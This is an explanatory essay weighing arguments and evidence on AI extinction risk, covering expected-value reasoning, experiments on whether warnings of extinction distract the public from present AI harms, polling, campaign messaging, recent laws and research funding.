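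The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. In February, Bengio and colleagues had called it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

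Even Erdil's date is only 14 years away, Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and Williams's covers three. "Long-term risk" is therefore a misleading name for what many of these people fear, if it is read as a statement about time. But the arrival of advanced AI and a catastrophe are separate events. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were almost certain that powerful AI would exist by 2100, yet still thought people would remain in charge for centuries.

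### An example with expected deaths

One common way to compare an unlikely disaster with a certain harm is to multiply the number of deaths each would cause by its probability. Suppose AI has some chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and a different problem is certain to kill 20 million over the same period. The 20 million figure is invented, and is far larger than the number of deaths attributed to AI so far.

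| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Compared with the certain 20 million | Expected lives saved by cutting the chance by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 25 times smaller | 80,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 4 times larger | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 40 times larger | 80 million |

The two dangers are equal if the probability of extinction is 0.25%, since 0.25% of 8 billion is 20 million. The 2022 superforecasters' median of 0.38% is above that threshold and the sceptics' 0.12% is below it, so two groups made up largely of the same kind of careful forecaster would rank the dangers differently. Since the size of the population and, in this example, the 20 million are not in dispute, the ranking depends on the probability, which is the figure people know least about.

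A government also needs to know what its money would achieve. If the same budget could either prevent all 20 million deaths or reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth, the two choices would prevent the same expected number of deaths when the probability of extinction is 2.5%. At 1%, extinction is still the larger danger, but preventing the certain deaths is the better use of the money. The one-tenth reduction is also a guess, and it affects the answer as much as the probability of extinction does.

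Defenders of this method say that people who refuse to name a probability still act on one. A government that spends nothing on a danger, for example, is treating it as negligible. The method also doesn't require precision, because someone confident that the risk is well above 0.25% does not need to choose between 2% and 20%. If the comparison is with a harm certain to kill 200,000 people, the threshold falls to 0.0025%. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned similarly, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

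Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than everything else. The example above avoids this problem by counting only people alive today, but a milder form arises if future generations count too. With a thousand times as many future lives at stake, even a 0.01% chance comes to 800 million expected deaths, and extinction ranks first in every row. The ranking then depends on a moral judgement about people who do not yet exist.

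Richards and colleagues also point out that the world spends little on deflecting asteroids, even though one could end humanity. The comparison is of limited help because astronomers can count craters and track large asteroids, which gives them good grounds for calling a collision unlikely. Nobody has equally good grounds for a low or high estimate of the risk from AI.

A more serious difficulty is that a person can invent any number of enormous but very unlikely disasters, including disasters caused by the precautions. A world authority strong enough to stop all dangerous AI research might become a permanent tyranny, and a long delay might deprive millions of people of a cure. A complete calculation would have to include these possibilities, whose probabilities are just as uncertain. Counting deaths also leaves out harms such as discrimination and lost privacy, which may matter a great deal.

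Narayanan and Kapoor would rather base policy on resilience, meaning measures that limit damage under many assumptions, such as better cybersecurity and stronger public institutions. This approach doesn't require agreeing on a probability of extinction, and it would help against an accumulative catastrophe as well as ordinary crime. But some decisions still depend on the probability. A ban on training more capable systems would be an expensive mistake if the chance of extinction were 0.01%, and could easily be justified if it were 10%.

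## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A person can accept that AI might cause human extinction and still object to how much others talk about it. The objection is that attention, money and legislative time are scarce, so whatever goes to a speculative disaster can't be spent on discrimination, fraud or unsafe chatbots. This is the AI ethics community's most frequent charge against the AI safety community, and some legislators have taken it up. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wrote that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee also accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

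The best-known version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and said the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. If they are right, a company that discusses what AI might do in 2040 can avoid questions about present harms, such as those about loan applicants its software has rejected.

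Distraction could also happen without anyone intending it. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that thought experiments about superhuman AI are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this does not make the scenarios they describe the greatest risk.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

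Price suggests a standard for AI based on commercial aviation, where about one flight in 10 million ends in a serious accident (roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year). Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the whole species. Anyone who sets the danger aside would therefore have to be almost certain that it is not real, and Price argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be that certain.

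The aviation figure is hard to apply because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, and one in 10 million per year is a very different standard from one in 10 million per century. Price also used to direct a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he is not neutral. But the rule is sound, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the subject deserves no attention.

Showing that extinction risk deserves attention does not answer the charge of distraction, because it could still take too much attention from present harms. Price recommends dealing with both kinds of risk together, but concedes that time and money are finite. Whether attention to one reduces attention to the other is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for public concern, lawmakers' time and research money.

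### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern directly. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons for three online experiments between February and June 2024, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style.

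Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and what impact they would have. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
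|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the charge of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment deserves more weight than the second because it had 4,800 participants rather than 3,000, and each rated every statement rather than only one of each type. Its published figures imply that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. However, it included only Americans, so nobody has repeated the British part of the second experiment.

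The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants gave existential and immediate risks similar impact ratings, which is odd if they were thinking of literal extinction. They may have given high ratings to anything that sounded serious.

The experiments measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, not of the years of coverage that critics worry about. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose one story for the front page. If a warning about extinction replaces a report on biased welfare software, readers lose the information in that report, and a comparison with people who read no headlines cannot detect that loss. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

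Sympathy for the AI safety community is unlikely to explain the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes publicised the study by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

A much smaller survey, done by a student for a course on AI safety, had similar results. Its 82 respondents were no less concerned about bias when they had first answered questions about AI safety, and they were more supportive of policies against bias. People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other (a modest correlation of 0.28). With so few respondents and several outcomes to compare, the increase in support could easily be due to chance. The survey is better evidence that talk of AI safety doesn't greatly reduce concern about bias than that it increases support for addressing it.

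### Which risks the public puts first

When asked directly, many people agree that AI could be disastrous. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024.

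People seem to think much less about AI's dangers when nobody raises the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. It seems that news of present harms, rather than warnings of extinction, prompted people to look up regulation.

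National surveys also suggest that people worry most about everyday harms. Jobs, privacy and criminal misuse were the top concerns in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). In Britain, 42% of adults deliberately limit their use of AI, mostly because of privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. A survey by the British science ministry, DSIT, found that 74% of respondents were concerned about inaccurate information from AI.

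Sources disagree about whether fear of losing control of AI has held steady or fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has stayed at around 60% in various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation, so the figures probably come from different questions. Neither trend fits the idea that extinction has come to dominate public concern.

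Talk of extinction probably does not reduce public concern about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about extinction, both before and after reading about extinction. Such talk could still reduce that concern slowly by influencing what editors and broadcasters choose to cover, but the experiments did not test for this.

### What makes people willing to act

Concern matters politically only if people do something about it. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It registered its plans in advance, and measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on the resulting index:

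- environmental harm: 100;
- job losses: 58;
- harm to relationships: 38;
- human extinction: 14, the lowest of all the harms tested.

The scores appear to be relative to the most mobilising harm, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Such an index can also make small differences look large. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, so at least some followed through on their answers. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the Lab warned in the proposal that messages which work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign.

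Anger, present harm and concern for others made people more willing to act. Extinction is at a disadvantage on at least the second, because it has not happened. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it also motivates people less because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth can change things, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. In their own test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk also came last, while jobs and children came first. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, but they also take extinction seriously, so the result was not especially convenient for them.

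Other research supports the high score for environmental harm. In an online experiment that Brodeur describes, negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies.

How the issues rank depends on the question asked. Job losses were the second-greatest concern in the Seismic Foundation's research, but they scored only 58 in the trial. The Social Change Lab also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. People can find a risk frightening or likely without believing that their signature would help.

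Willingness to act is even weaker evidence of danger. Residents will campaign against a noisy road more readily than against radon, a natural gas that can collect in houses and cause lung cancer, because they can hear the road and know whom to blame. The trial's scores for extinction and environmental harm do not affect how likely extinction is or how much water data centres use.

The trial does suggest a different version of the charge, that campaigners who spend their money on the message that moves people least lose support another message could have won. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, with a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching takes far more effort than signing. Talk of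 extinction may also work better on politicians than on the public. ControlAI, with three full-time staff, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and extinction, since they can use the first to introduce the second. The consultancy Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many people would respond as the participants did.

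### Laws and official attention

Surveys of individuals provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but leaves open how such talk affects political agendas, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites the opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

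Recent American laws suggest that legislators can deal with both kinds of risk at once. In its 2025 session, California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and SB 243, the first state law on AI companion chatbots. New York adopted a law on advanced models that December, and Illinois adopted one in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits. Britain extended its Online Safety Act to AI chatbots after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others.

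These laws show that attention to catastrophe does not prevent action on present harms, but not what else legislators would have passed with more time. Most of the successful measures on present harms protect children or victims of sexual imagery, so bias could still be losing attention, perhaps to child safety as much as to extinction.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* expresses the hope that public anger about chatbots and data centres will produce rules that also help against catastrophic risks, but says that this overlap is its least proven claim.

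The clearest case of an official body dropping one subject for another is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which stopped covering bias when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Even this case does not quite fit the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because the institute kept covering other near-term risks, such as crime, and the government was also moving away from the language of the AI safety community.

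Economic competition may explain weak rules on present harms better than talk of extinction does. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, found that the European Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan mentions innovation 62 times, but refers to fundamental rights or public values only in connection with the AI Act, a law the Commission also wants to simplify. PauseAI complains of a similar loss for its own cause in a petition called *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, which objects that the theme of the international AI summits has changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". If groups focused on present harms and groups focused on extinction have both lost ground, they are unlikely to have lost it to each other.

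Companies have also had more opportunity than either community to influence officials. In Britain, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 meetings at ministerial level, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. This supports the *Nature* editorial's claim that companies benefit from weak regulation, but not its claim that they get weak regulation by talking about extinction, since they can ask for lighter rules directly.

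The claim that talk of extinction distracts policymakers from present harms is unproven, and the available evidence leans against it as a general rule. A proper test would compare how many hearings, consultations and bills dealt with present harms before and after the 2023 warnings, and allow for AI's rapid growth over the same period. Without that comparison, critics who cite the subjects that officials dropped and opponents who cite the laws that passed can't show what would have happened had the warnings not been made.

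### Research money

A direct trade-off seems most likely in funding. A government with a fixed research budget cannot spend the same pound on both testing AI systems for weapons-related skills and auditing welfare software.

The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, an extract from a 2023 article in *Science*, describes the pattern that worries critics. Big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems, and the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general AI models. The timing does not show that the companies cut those teams to fund AI safety. Technology companies were cutting many kinds of jobs in that period, and a team that costs money without earning any would have been at risk anyway. Similarly, the taskforce took nothing from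 researchers on bias if the government would otherwise have spent the £100 million on a supercomputer.

The evidence from charitable funding is mixed. The large donations that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported for work on existential risk did not stop other foundations from later setting up the $500 million Humanity AI programme. Donors who fear extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention or animal welfare rather than to research on discrimination. If so, their money added to total spending on AI risks, though it may have drawn skilled staff and public attention towards extinction risk.

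A single grant can also fund work on both present harms and extinction. The Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to test messages about job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and existential risk in the same study, and planned to interview campaigners on algorithmic justice and labour as well as AI safety. The sum is tiny, and the request shows only that the two subjects need not have separate budgets.

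Talk of extinction could plausibly draw funding away from work on present harms, particularly inside companies and government departments with fixed budgets, but nobody has demonstrated this on a large scale. To show it, researchers would need several years of spending data from the same funders, sorted by the risk each project studied, and some idea of which projects the funders turned down. The sorting would be difficult because a budget for "AI safety" can pay for research on fraud as well as on loss of control.
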